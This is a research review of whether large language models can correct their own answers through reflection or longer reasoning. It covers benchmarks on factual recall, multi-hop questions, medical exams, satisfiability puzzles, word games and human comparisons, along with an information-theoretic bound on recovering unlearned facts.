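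False answers became more common in several models. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered falsely rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. Most of the new false answers did not replace correct ones. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of those on SimpleQA and over 85% on the other two benchmarks came from questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

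Zhao and colleagues give an example in which gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, it considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested that the year was "maybe" 2005 and began to produce support for that guess. It wrote that it recalled reading the announcement, that Mylopoulos's CV might list the award under 2005, and that the society's website listed him under that year. The model had no access to any of these sources. It became more certain as this material accumulated and answered 2005, but the reference answer is 1993.

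Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. The example fits well, but their statistical evidence is weaker. Wrong final answers from gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This percentage would fall in longer reasoning even if the wrong answer appeared after the same number of words.

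Two models gave fewer false answers when they reasoned more, mostly because they declined more questions. On SimpleQA, the rate of false answers fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 points for a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Of the false answers that Grok stopped giving, 93% became refusals and only 7% became correct answers. For the DeepSeek model, 89% became refusals.

Sampling more answers did not recover many missing facts either. The researchers took a majority vote over up to 15 answers from each of five models. Voting reduced false answers, again mainly through refusals, but most models gained little or no accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, about 4 points on SimpleQA, using 15 times the computation. Voting helped GPT-3.5 much more on school mathematics, where the model could often work out the right answer on another attempt.

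### Why a fixed model cannot add a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why more reasoning can only help so much. It applies to what they call arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from the question or from other facts. A stranger's birthday is an example. Until you look it up, every date is equally likely, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help.

Let A be the right answer to question x, M the trained model, T everything that the model writes while it works on the question, and y₁ its final answer. With reflection, T includes the first answer and the critique. The model's weights don't change during this process, and nothing else supplies information. Whatever T reveals about the right answer must therefore come from M, and whatever y₁ reveals must come from T. In the notation of information theory:

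I(A; y₁ | x) ≤ I(A; T | x) ≤ I(A; M | x)

I(A; M | x) is the mutual information between the answer and the model given question x. It measures how much the trained model reduces uncertainty about the answer to that question. The inequalities follow from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about something.

A limit on information also limits accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers, then

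chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | x) + log 2) / log m

Suppose the model learned nothing about a person's birthday. The mutual information is then zero and, with 365 possible birthdays, m is 365. The formula gives an error rate of at least 88%, regardless of the prompt or the number of rounds of reflection. The true error rate would be 99.7%, since the model could only guess, so the bound is correct but loose. For a yes-or-no question, m is 2 and the bound is zero, so the formula doesn't rule out any error rate.

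The argument also explains why models make more false statements when they are more willing to answer. The share of questions answered falsely is the share answered minus the share answered correctly. If a model lacks the information to get more questions right, each additional question it answers adds a false answer.

However, the limit applies only to facts the model never learned. GPT-5 may fail to produce a stored fact in its first answer, and further processing can then recover it without adding any information to the model. Reflection can also correct a misconception if the model has learned the truth as well.

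Nor does it apply to questions whose answers follow from the prompt. In the problem about Terry's yogurt, the quantities and prices in the question fix the answer at $75. A more general form of the bound makes the difference clear. Let H(A | x) be the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known:

chance of a wrong answer ≥ (H(A | x) − I(A; M | x) − log 2) / log m

For an arbitrary fact, H(A | x) takes its maximum value, log m, which gives the earlier formula. For the yogurt problem it is zero, because only one answer is consistent with the question. The right-hand side is then negative, and since no probability is below zero, the bound allows any error rate. A model that gets this problem wrong has the information it needs but has calculated incorrectly, and another attempt can correct the calculation.

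When a model receives source text, that text is part of x. The passages about Miller, MacColl and Seeger determine the nationality of Miller's wife, so the argument places no limit on how well GPT-3.5 could do on the HotpotQA test by Li and colleagues. Reflection lowered its score even though the prompt contained all the information it needed.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on 200 questions that require finding obscure web pages. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the share of false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

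### How a review could break a chain of facts

When a model reviews its answer to a multi-hop question, it can go wrong at any link in the chain of facts. The table below illustrates this with the question about the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife. The doubts in the table are invented and do not come from GPT-3.5's critiques. The model's first answer, "American", is right, and the model has the passages in its context.

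| Link | Evidence in the passages | A mistaken doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Miller is Ewan MacColl | MacColl was Miller's stage name | No passage mentions a wife under the name Miller, so the text doesn't answer the question |
| MacColl's wife was Peggy Seeger | They were married until his death in 1989 | The question may refer to an earlier wife |
| Seeger is American | The passage calls her an American folksinger | She has lived in Britain for over 30 years, so she should count as British |

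Any one of these doubts could lead the model to abandon the right answer. In a closed-book test, the model would have to recall each link in the chain again, and it might invent a detail that supports a doubt.

Small error rates add up over a chain. If a review wrongly rejected 5% of sound links, independently of one another, it would overturn about 10% of right answers that have two links and 19% of those that have four. If 80% of first answers are right, as they were for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, overturning 10% of those right answers lowers accuracy by about 8 points. Reflection would have to correct about 40% of the wrong answers to make up for that loss.

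The results by Li and colleagues suggest that the number of links was not the main reason right answers became wrong, though that explanation is plausible. If it were the main reason, reflection should have done the most harm on questions that need several passages. Instead, in their test with planted answers, reflection stopped helping at a lower response accuracy on easy questions, most of which need only one passage, than on hard ones. The high share of right first answers explains the loss better. A more direct test would record the link at issue in each critique and compare how often reflection makes right answers wrong on one-link and two-link questions.

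Zhao and colleagues report a case in which a model rejected a correct link in a closed-book question from FRAMES. The question was who the main villain is in the game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the game is *Borderlands 2*, from 2012, and the villain is Handsome Jack. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, chose a *Borderlands* game from 2014, and invented a plot for it about an alien ship called the Ark. Late in its reasoning, it considered the correct two games with the correct years, but rejected them, writing "But 2022 is not 10 years prior," and gave the Ark as its final answer.

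### Closed-book tests that require several facts

Despite such failures, reasoning before the first answer often helps more with chains than with single facts. Zhao and colleagues compared six models with thinking turned on and with little or none:

| Accuracy without and with thinking | SimpleQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 14.6% → 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 22.0% → 47.1% |
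| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 16.9% → 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 50.4% → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 8.3% → 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 8.6% → 18.3% |

Five of the six models gained more on FRAMES. The two Qwen models gained nothing on single facts, presumably because they had not learned most of them, but roughly doubled their scores on FRAMES. Part of GPT-5's rise came from answering more often, since without thinking it declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions. But its accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, from about 58% to 81%.

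One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that she would have been born in 1958, ran out of tokens, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, went through the prime ministers of the period, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Of the false answers across FRAMES that disappeared with the larger budget, 71.5% became right answers rather than refusals, so Gemini had stored the necessary facts and needed more tokens to combine them.

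Gekhman and colleagues, however, found that thinking helped no more on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones. Only about 100 of their 1,000 questions had such a label, so the estimate is imprecise, and those questions may have been easier to work through than the ones in FRAMES.

The gains on FRAMES are compatible with the losses from reflection on HotpotQA, because thinking before the first answer lets the model build the chain of facts, whereas a critique examines a chain that may already be sound. Intrinsic reflection produced no gains in the closed-book HotpotQA test by Huang and colleagues, where the models reviewed finished answers. More reasoning also adds little once a model has done some. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES when their reasoning effort rose from low to medium, and nothing more at high effort.

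### Medical questions

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested intrinsic reflection on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. MedQA comes from US medical licensing exams, HeadQA from Spanish specialist exams, and PubMedQA from summaries of research papers. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step, answered, and then reviewed their reasoning for up to ten rounds, stopping when they found no error. The last column gives the change in accuracy as a number of questions.

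| | First answer | After reflection | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 87.8% | 88.8% | about +13 of 1,273 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedQA | 74.8% | 76.0% | about +15 of 1,273 |
| GPT-4o, HeadQA | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 of 244 |
| GPT-4o mini, HeadQA | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 of 244 |
| GPT-4o, PubMedQA | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 of 500 |
| GPT-4o mini, PubMedQA | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 of 500 |

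The effects are small, partly because GPT-4o accepted its first answer on more than 85% of the questions in each set. The reflection prompt made this easy, since the model could just reply that it was satisfied. More rounds of reflection did not steadily improve the results.

First-answer accuracy alone does not explain whether reflection helped or hurt here. GPT-4o's accuracy rose on MedQA, where it started at 87.8%, but fell on PubMedQA, where it started at 70.8% and had more errors to fix. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the reasoning each set requires. A MedQA question often describes a patient, and the model has to choose between several plausible diagnoses, so rechecking its assumptions may reveal a symptom it overlooked. On PubMedQA, the model may have misread the research evidence and can repeat the mistake on a second reading.

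They do not test this explanation or state whether the models saw the PubMedQA summaries or had to answer from memory. If the summaries were missing, the loss would be a failure to recall research findings. If the models had them, the loss would resemble GPT-3.5's on HotpotQA with supplied text. The MedQA result is easier to classify because the prompt contained only the exam question. The models had to recall the medical facts, but they could compare each possible diagnosis with the details of the case.

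## Tasks where an answer can be checked against the question

Some questions, unlike those in MedQA, contain everything you need to check an answer. For example, you can confirm that a completed sudoku is right without knowing how someone solved it. Verifiability is how easily you can check an answer against conditions stated in the question. It may explain why reflection helps on some tasks and not on others.

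Stav and colleagues tested this idea with 234 logic satisfiability puzzles, about 900 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, 200 multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. They used Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the stronger Gemini Pro. The models reflected once on each answer, at temperature 0 and without outside feedback. Google withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro partway through the study, so the Gemini Pro results for Humanity's Last Exam and two of the games come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

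### Why a satisfiability answer is hard to find and easy to check

A satisfiability puzzle asks for a true-or-false value for each of several variables, chosen so that every clause holds. A clause is a list of options joined by "or", and it holds if at least one of them is true. A dinner invitation with three rules can be written this way:

- Invite Ann or Ben: (A or B)
- Invite Ann only if you also invite Cara: (not A or C)
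- Don't invite both Ben and Cara: (not B or not C)

Inviting all three people breaks the third rule. Dropping Cara fixes that but breaks the second rule, because Ann is still coming. Dropping Ben instead satisfies all three rules. Finding an answer takes trial and error because fixing one rule can break another, but checking an answer takes only one pass through the rules.

Each extra variable doubles the number of possible answers. The puzzle that Stav and colleagues print has 19 variables and 40 clauses, so it has 524,288 possible answers, but checking one takes only 40 short steps. In random puzzles with clauses of the same lengths, a guess would satisfy all 40 clauses about once in 600 tries.

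The printed puzzle is probably easy for a dedicated solving program. It has 2.1 clauses per variable, while random puzzles with three options per clause are hardest for such programs at about 4.26 (Zhang, Chen and Chen, *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, 2026). The comparison is loose because the printed puzzle's clauses vary in length. The ratio may also be a poor measure of difficulty for language models, since *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) found that it did not reliably predict their accuracy. The number of variables seems to matter more. Zhang, Chen and Chen found that models had very limited ability to solve puzzles with more than 25 variables, so gains on small puzzles may not carry over to large ones.

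### Results on the puzzles

| Satisfiability puzzles | First-answer accuracy | Revised accuracy | Harmful changes (share of all puzzles) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 2.1% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.4% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

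All five gains were statistically significant. The models fixed at least half of their wrong answers and changed a right answer to a wrong one only about seven times in 1,170 reviews. Mistral made five of those changes. At these rates, the break-even accuracy is 89% for Mistral and about 99% or more for the other models, so even Gemini, which started at 97%, could gain.

The structure of the puzzles offers a simple explanation. A right answer satisfies every clause, so a careful check finds no errors. If the answer is wrong, the check finds a particular clause that fails, and that clause contains the variables the model could change.

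### Results on the harder benchmarks

| Change in accuracy, in points | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH, short answers | +8.6 | +3.2 | +11.7 | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | −1.3 | −0.5 | +3.8 | +5.8 | +1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +3.0 | +2.5 | +6.5 | +7.0 | +1.2 |

Reflection usually helped here too, but it also caused more harmful changes. These reached 13.25% of questions for Claude Haiku on multiple-choice BBEH. On that set and on Humanity's Last Exam, only DeepSeek and Flash Lite gained significantly.

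The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence that the models found their errors. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, although it kept only 23% of its right answers. It started with eight times as many wrong answers as right ones, so correcting a small share of them more than made up for the losses. If a question has five options, picking at random among the other four would correct 25% of wrong answers. None of the five models corrected more than 19%. Guessing can't explain the gains on the satisfiability puzzles in the same way, because a random answer is very unlikely to be correct.

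### Which BBEH subtasks gained

BBEH has 23 subtasks, which allowed Stav and colleagues to test verifiability within one benchmark. They asked two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate each subtask from 1 to 100 for verifiability and for reasoning intensity, meaning how much reasoning it takes to produce an answer. They then compared the average ratings with the change in accuracy after reflection, averaged over the five models. Some of the results were:

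| Subtask | Reasoning intensity | Verifiability | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic puzzles with many clues) | 97 | 36 | +16.2 |
| Object counting | 34 | 70 | +10.1 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 66 | 83 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Sarcasm detection | 22 | 18 | −3.4 |
| Movie recommendation | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

The gains had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning intensity. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The pattern is clearest among the five subtasks that scored below 35 on both ratings, where results ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 1.1. All of the other 18 gained except geometric shapes, but for these subtasks the ratings are a rough guide at best. Dyck languages had the highest verifiability and gained only 3.1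 points.

On BBEH, first-answer accuracy had almost no correlation with the gains from reflection (0.05), so it would not have been enough to predict where reflection helped. This is compatible with the accuracy formula, because the retention and recovery rates can also differ between subtasks.

These correlations call for some caution. The two raters ranked the subtasks very similarly (correlations of 0.86 for verifiability and 0.97 for reasoning intensity), but both were language models and could share misjudgements. Each subtask had only about 39 questions. The correlation with verifiability was significant for three of the five individual models, and the correlation with reasoning intensity for two.

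The prompts may also explain part of the link with reasoning intensity. For BBEH, the first prompt told the model that it was "a precise short-answer engine" or the multiple-choice equivalent, and the revision prompt added that it could think step by step. Subtasks that need a lot of reasoning would benefit most from that permission, even if the model learned nothing from reviewing its first answer. The results for Humanity's Last Exam don't have this problem because the first prompt there already asked for step-by-step reasoning.

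### Word games and over-revision in Codenames

Several moves may be reasonable in the word games, so Stav and colleagues describe reflection in them as a second opinion. In their version of Codenames, one player sees three target words and three decoys and gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to the targets. One game had the targets "singer", "tattoo" and "long" and the decoys "whiteboard", "rope" and "sole". The partner scores a point for each target and loses one for each decoy. The model reviewed its clue before giving it and could accept or replace it.

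| Codenames | Clues changed | Average score without reflection | Average score with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.889 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.0% | 1.198 | 1.289 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.2% | 0.950 | 1.030 |
| Mistral Large | 47.8% | 1.178 | 1.215 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.4% | 1.890 | 2.068 |

Claude Haiku replaced nearly every clue and was the only model whose score fell. Stav and colleagues interpret this as over-revision, with the model discarding good clues along with bad ones, and suggest that a very high rate of change is a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. But Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and gained significantly, so the rate alone does not show whether the changes are good. Haiku also doesn't over-revise on every task, since it changed only 2.1% of its moves in Hangman and made no harmful changes on the satisfiability puzzles.

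A clue is harder to check than a satisfiability answer because its success depends on how the partner interprets it. Wordle guesses are easier to check. The player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and feedback after each guess rules out some letters. A review could catch the mistake of reusing one of those letters. Flash Lite's score rose from 0.088 to 0.275, on a scale where 1 means guessing the word on the first turn and 0 means failing.

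Mistral changed 0.0% of its Wordle guesses on review, yet it scored 0.018 without reflection and 0.003 with it. Something other than reflection must have caused the difference, even at a temperature of 0, so similarly small changes in the other Wordle scores are weak evidence that reflection helped or hurt.

### Small gains for the strongest models

Gemini Pro gained on every benchmark, but usually by less than the other models. On the satisfiability puzzles, it had only seven wrong answers to fix. But on Humanity's Last Exam, it gained only 1.2 points even though about two thirds of its first answers were wrong. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason.

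Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found evidence for this in other models. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models. Asking these models to judge their own finished answers helped very little. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models used such phrases in only 1–2% of solutions and benefited more from a separate check.

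### Did checking cause the gains?

Stav and colleagues did not compare reflection with an equal number of independent answers, but their figures allow a partial test of whether an extra attempt alone explains the gains. Mistral solved 35% of all puzzles on its first attempt. If reflection only gave it another attempt of the same quality, it should have solved at most about 35% of the puzzles it had missed, and probably fewer, since those would tend to be harder. It solved 50% of them, so an extra attempt of the same quality can't explain its whole gain. The test is less decisive for Haiku, DeepSeek and Flash Lite, whose recovery rates were slightly below their first-answer accuracy.

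The second attempt may also have been better because the instructions were better. Stav and colleagues first asked the model for an answer that satisfied all the clauses. In the reflection prompt, they told it to check the clauses one by one, explained when a clause holds, and asked whether every variable had a value. They tried not to give the model new information at this stage, and a checking procedure reveals nothing about the right answer. But they could have included the same procedure in the first prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model gained from reviewing a finished answer.

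In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) gave models an arbitrary answer (always 1 for mathematics) to check before solving each problem. This consistently beat ordinary step-by-step prompting across eight Qwen and Llama models, even though the models had no answer of their own to review.

Checking a wrong answer can help a model find the right one, as a well-known puzzle illustrates. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents. If a model first tests a price of $1 for the ball, it has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. Writing down how both conditions apply makes the right answer of 5 cents easier to find. The models in the satisfiability test might have benefited in the same way from checking any assignment, even one they hadn't proposed.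 Giving them a random assignment to check would test this.

Some apparent corrections may also be repairs to an answer's format. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated changes in the answer from changes in whether a scoring program could read it. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters seemed to gain 14.5 points on MMLU exam questions, but only 0.8 points came from cases where both answers were readable. They did not test satisfiability puzzles, but an incomplete list of values would fail such a puzzle, and the reflection prompt specifically asked about completeness. Stav and colleagues do not report how many first answers were incomplete or unreadable.

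Comparing tasks is also harder because only BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam involved a separate critique. Stav and colleagues reply that they compared first and revised answers only within each benchmark. The gain on each benchmark therefore still holds, but their explanation for the low rate of harmful changes on the puzzles depends on a comparison between benchmarks. Testing the same questions with and without a separate critique would show how much of the difference in that rate comes from the task.

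### How far this revises the older claim

Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that models could not yet correct their own reasoning. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks with prompting alone, but they made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. One example is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and anyone can check the result with simple arithmetic. The gains on satisfiability puzzles fit this exception.

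But an easy check only helps if the model can carry it out. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 solve 100 problems of each of several types and review its answers for up to 15 rounds, stopping when it accepted one. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no two linked points match. Checking an answer only requires looking at each link, yet reflection lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 16% to 2%. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques often described links that did not exist. Accuracy also fell in the Game of 24, from 5% to 3%, but rose from 40% to 55% on plans for stacking blocks.

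Stechly and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's reviews with a program that checked colourings correctly. When they repeated the original question up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer, accuracy reached 40%. Adding detailed feedback did not raise accuracy further. GPT-4 could often find a valid colouring within a few attempts but could not recognise one. The models of 2025 and 2026 seem much better at this kind of checking, though the older test also gave GPT-4 more rounds in which to abandon a right answer.

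Lu and colleagues provide broader evidence that the task matters. Instead of asking models to rate how easy checking is, they had models judge answers to nine benchmarks and calculated how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. This gain in accuracy was larger for mathematics, sudoku and satisfiability puzzles than for questions that depend on specialised or everyday knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. The gain was largest when the judge came from a different model family, and small on every task when models judged their own answers.

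The claim that models cannot correct themselves is therefore too strong for recent models on small puzzles whose conditions are all in the question. Whether they can correct their reasoning is less clear, because a model can detect that an assignment breaks a clause, and find another assignment that doesn't, without identifying the mistake that led to its first answer.

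## Noticing an error and fixing it

A broken clause in a satisfiability puzzle also points to a repair, but most tasks offer less help. A model may suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, or it may be able to work out the right answer but never look for a mistake. The recovery rate combines noticing and fixing:

recovery rate = share of wrong answers changed × share of those changes that are right

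The recovery rate alone can't show whether a model is worse at noticing its errors or at fixing them. A model that changes 60% of its wrong answers and gets a third of those changes right has a recovery rate of 20%, as does a model that changes 25% of its wrong answers and gets four fifths of those changes right.

### People and models revising the same answers

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had both people and models answer questions, then see each question again with their earlier answer and decide whether to keep it. In the first of three tasks, they read 908 film reviews and estimated the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. In the second, MalAlgoQA, they saw a mathematics question with one selected answer, which could be wrong, and chose which of four explanations led to that answer. The third, TISER, consists of questions about the order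 and timing of events in a text.

The film-rating score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimated and true ratings, so lower is better. The table shows each score before and after revision.

| | Film ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA (accuracy) | TISER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
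| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. Every model got worse at rating films, with errors rising by between 5.1% (Mistral) and 29.2% (Claude). The models' results on MalAlgoQA and TISER were mixed, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.6 points.

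Tao and colleagues tested two newer OpenAI models only on MalAlgoQA. After revision, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, or about three of the 709 questions, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, or about eight. They don't explain why the smaller model scored so much higher.

The contrast between people and models is weaker than it first looks. On TISER, the average person gained 1.8 points and Claude gained 1.2, a difference of one or two questions out of 250. On film ratings, people had more room to improve. Even after revising, the average person was less accurate than four of the five models were before revising. People may also have learned from practice. Only 10 to 15 people worked on each task, so each must have rated a few hundred reviews, while the models' weights stayed the same.

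Tao and colleagues attribute the models' failure to the lack of outside information. But people received none between the passes either, and they improved, so the lack of it can't explain the difference.

### Why the film ratings got worse

A film review can fit more than one rating, whereas a puzzle's clauses determine which answers are valid. A warm review with two complaints might go with a 7 or an 8, and rereading it won't settle which. When the models changed their ratings, they showed little ability to pick out the wrong ones. Depending on the model, they changed wrong ratings 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

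Undirected changes are enough to raise the error. If a rating is off by e and the model shifts it by s, the new squared error is

(e + s)² = e² + 2es + s²

If the model shifts ratings up and down equally often, regardless of the ratings' errors, the middle term averages to zero. The mean squared error then rises by the average of s². Claude's mean squared error rose by 0.464, the same as if it had moved 46% of its ratings by one point in a random direction.

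Tao and colleagues suggest instead that revised ratings drift towards the model's default rating. They found that, for all five models, revision made the text of an answer more like the model's typical answer to the same question. But they report this for MalAlgoQA, where accuracy hardly changed, so it is only indirect evidence about film ratings. They acknowledge that other explanations would also fit.

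The prompt caused part of the loss. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when the model had written it, and asked the model to agree or disagree. Tao and colleagues then tried a neutral prompt that told the models to revise a film rating only if they identified a specific error. The models changed far fewer ratings, and the loss shrank but did not disappear. The paper gives no figures for this test.

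A second attempt was not harmful in itself. In ten repeated runs, Tao and colleagues compared revised answers with new ones that the same model gave without seeing its first answer. For all five models, errors in film ratings were 7.9% to 28.7% larger when the model revised. On MalAlgoQA, the only significant difference was for Claude, which scored 2 points lower when it revised. On TISER, Claude scored 1.8 points higher when it revised. This gain is significant by the paper's own test, although the paper reports no significant gains.

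The models also revised answers from people and from one another. On film ratings, they made other models' answers worse in almost every pairing but mostly improved people's answers, which had been less accurate. Tao and colleagues conclude that the problem is how models revise, not the answers they receive. This result suggests that both matter, since the same models helped when the starting answers were weaker.

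### Why noticing errors may not raise accuracy

On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, which suggests they could detect their errors. However, their accuracy barely changed.

When most first answers are right, even ratios this high may not improve accuracy, because many changes to wrong answers lead to another wrong option. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and a third of its changes to wrong answers are correct, as they would be if it guessed among the other three options. If it changes 1% of its right answers, it loses 8. To break even, it has to change 24 of its 200 wrong answers, or 12%, which is 12 times the rate for right answers. At DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy of 94.8%, it would have to change wrong answers about 55 times as often as right ones.

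Models' comments on their own reasoning also contain some information about errors. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined the written reasoning of three reasoning models on difficult mathematics and science questions. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the model commented on them favourably, 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it was negative. A model that discarded every step it criticised would therefore have lost many correct ones.

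### Fixing an answer after learning that it is wrong

To test fixing separately from noticing, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each of their MalAlgoQA answers was right, but not which option was correct. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
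| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |

Mistral and Llama did about half as well as guessing. They may have repeated the rejected answer or switched to another plausible wrong one. Tao and colleagues do not report how often each happened. For these two models, better error detection alone would have fixed only about one wrong answer in six.

The feedback was more reliable at protecting right answers. The models kept at least 97% of them, and accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary reflection.

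### Detecting, locating and correcting

Li split the task further into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the faulty step, and correcting the solution. Li asked the three models to repair their wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and, separately, to say whether each solution was correct. In another test, the repair prompt included the model's own judgement of where the error was.

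| | Errors detected | Errors repaired | Repaired with location hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5 classified most of its wrong solutions as incorrect but repaired few of them. Claude repaired almost three times as many wrong solutions as it detected. The repair prompt included an instruction to check each step, so Claude may have solved some problems again rather than fixed an error it had found.

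Li tested only wrong solutions, so the detection rates are weak evidence that a model can tell wrong solutions from right ones. A model that called every solution incorrect would detect 100% of the errors but also reject every correct solution. GPT-3.5 may have been good at finding errors, or it may have tended to report them even in correct solutions.

When the models were given hints about the error's location, GPT-3.5's repairs fell from 45 to 26 and Claude's from 43 to 19. DeepSeek's rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, contrary to Li's claim that the hints hurt all three models. The models generated the hints themselves, so many hints may have pointed to the wrong step and distracted the models from the real error.

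### Errors in the model's own text

A model may be able to recognise an error but fail to look for it in its own writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places. For example, after the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", the sentence "The answer is 3" could appear in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In the second case, the model continued writing from there. Tsui measured the gap as

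blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with it in the user's text)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The average accuracies show how large the gap was on each set of questions:

| | Error in user's text | Error in model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| School mathematics with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% |
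| Mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The models were clearly able to correct many of these errors, since adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary chat datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on", so models were rarely trained on text in which a writer stops to correct a mistake. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

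Tsui's test measures whether models correct themselves without being asked to review anything, so the 64.5% figure is not the share of errors they would miss after a reflection prompt. Such a prompt may have some of the effect that "Wait" had here. The comparison also changes more than whose text contains the error. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning, but when the error is in the model's own reply, the answer may already look finished.

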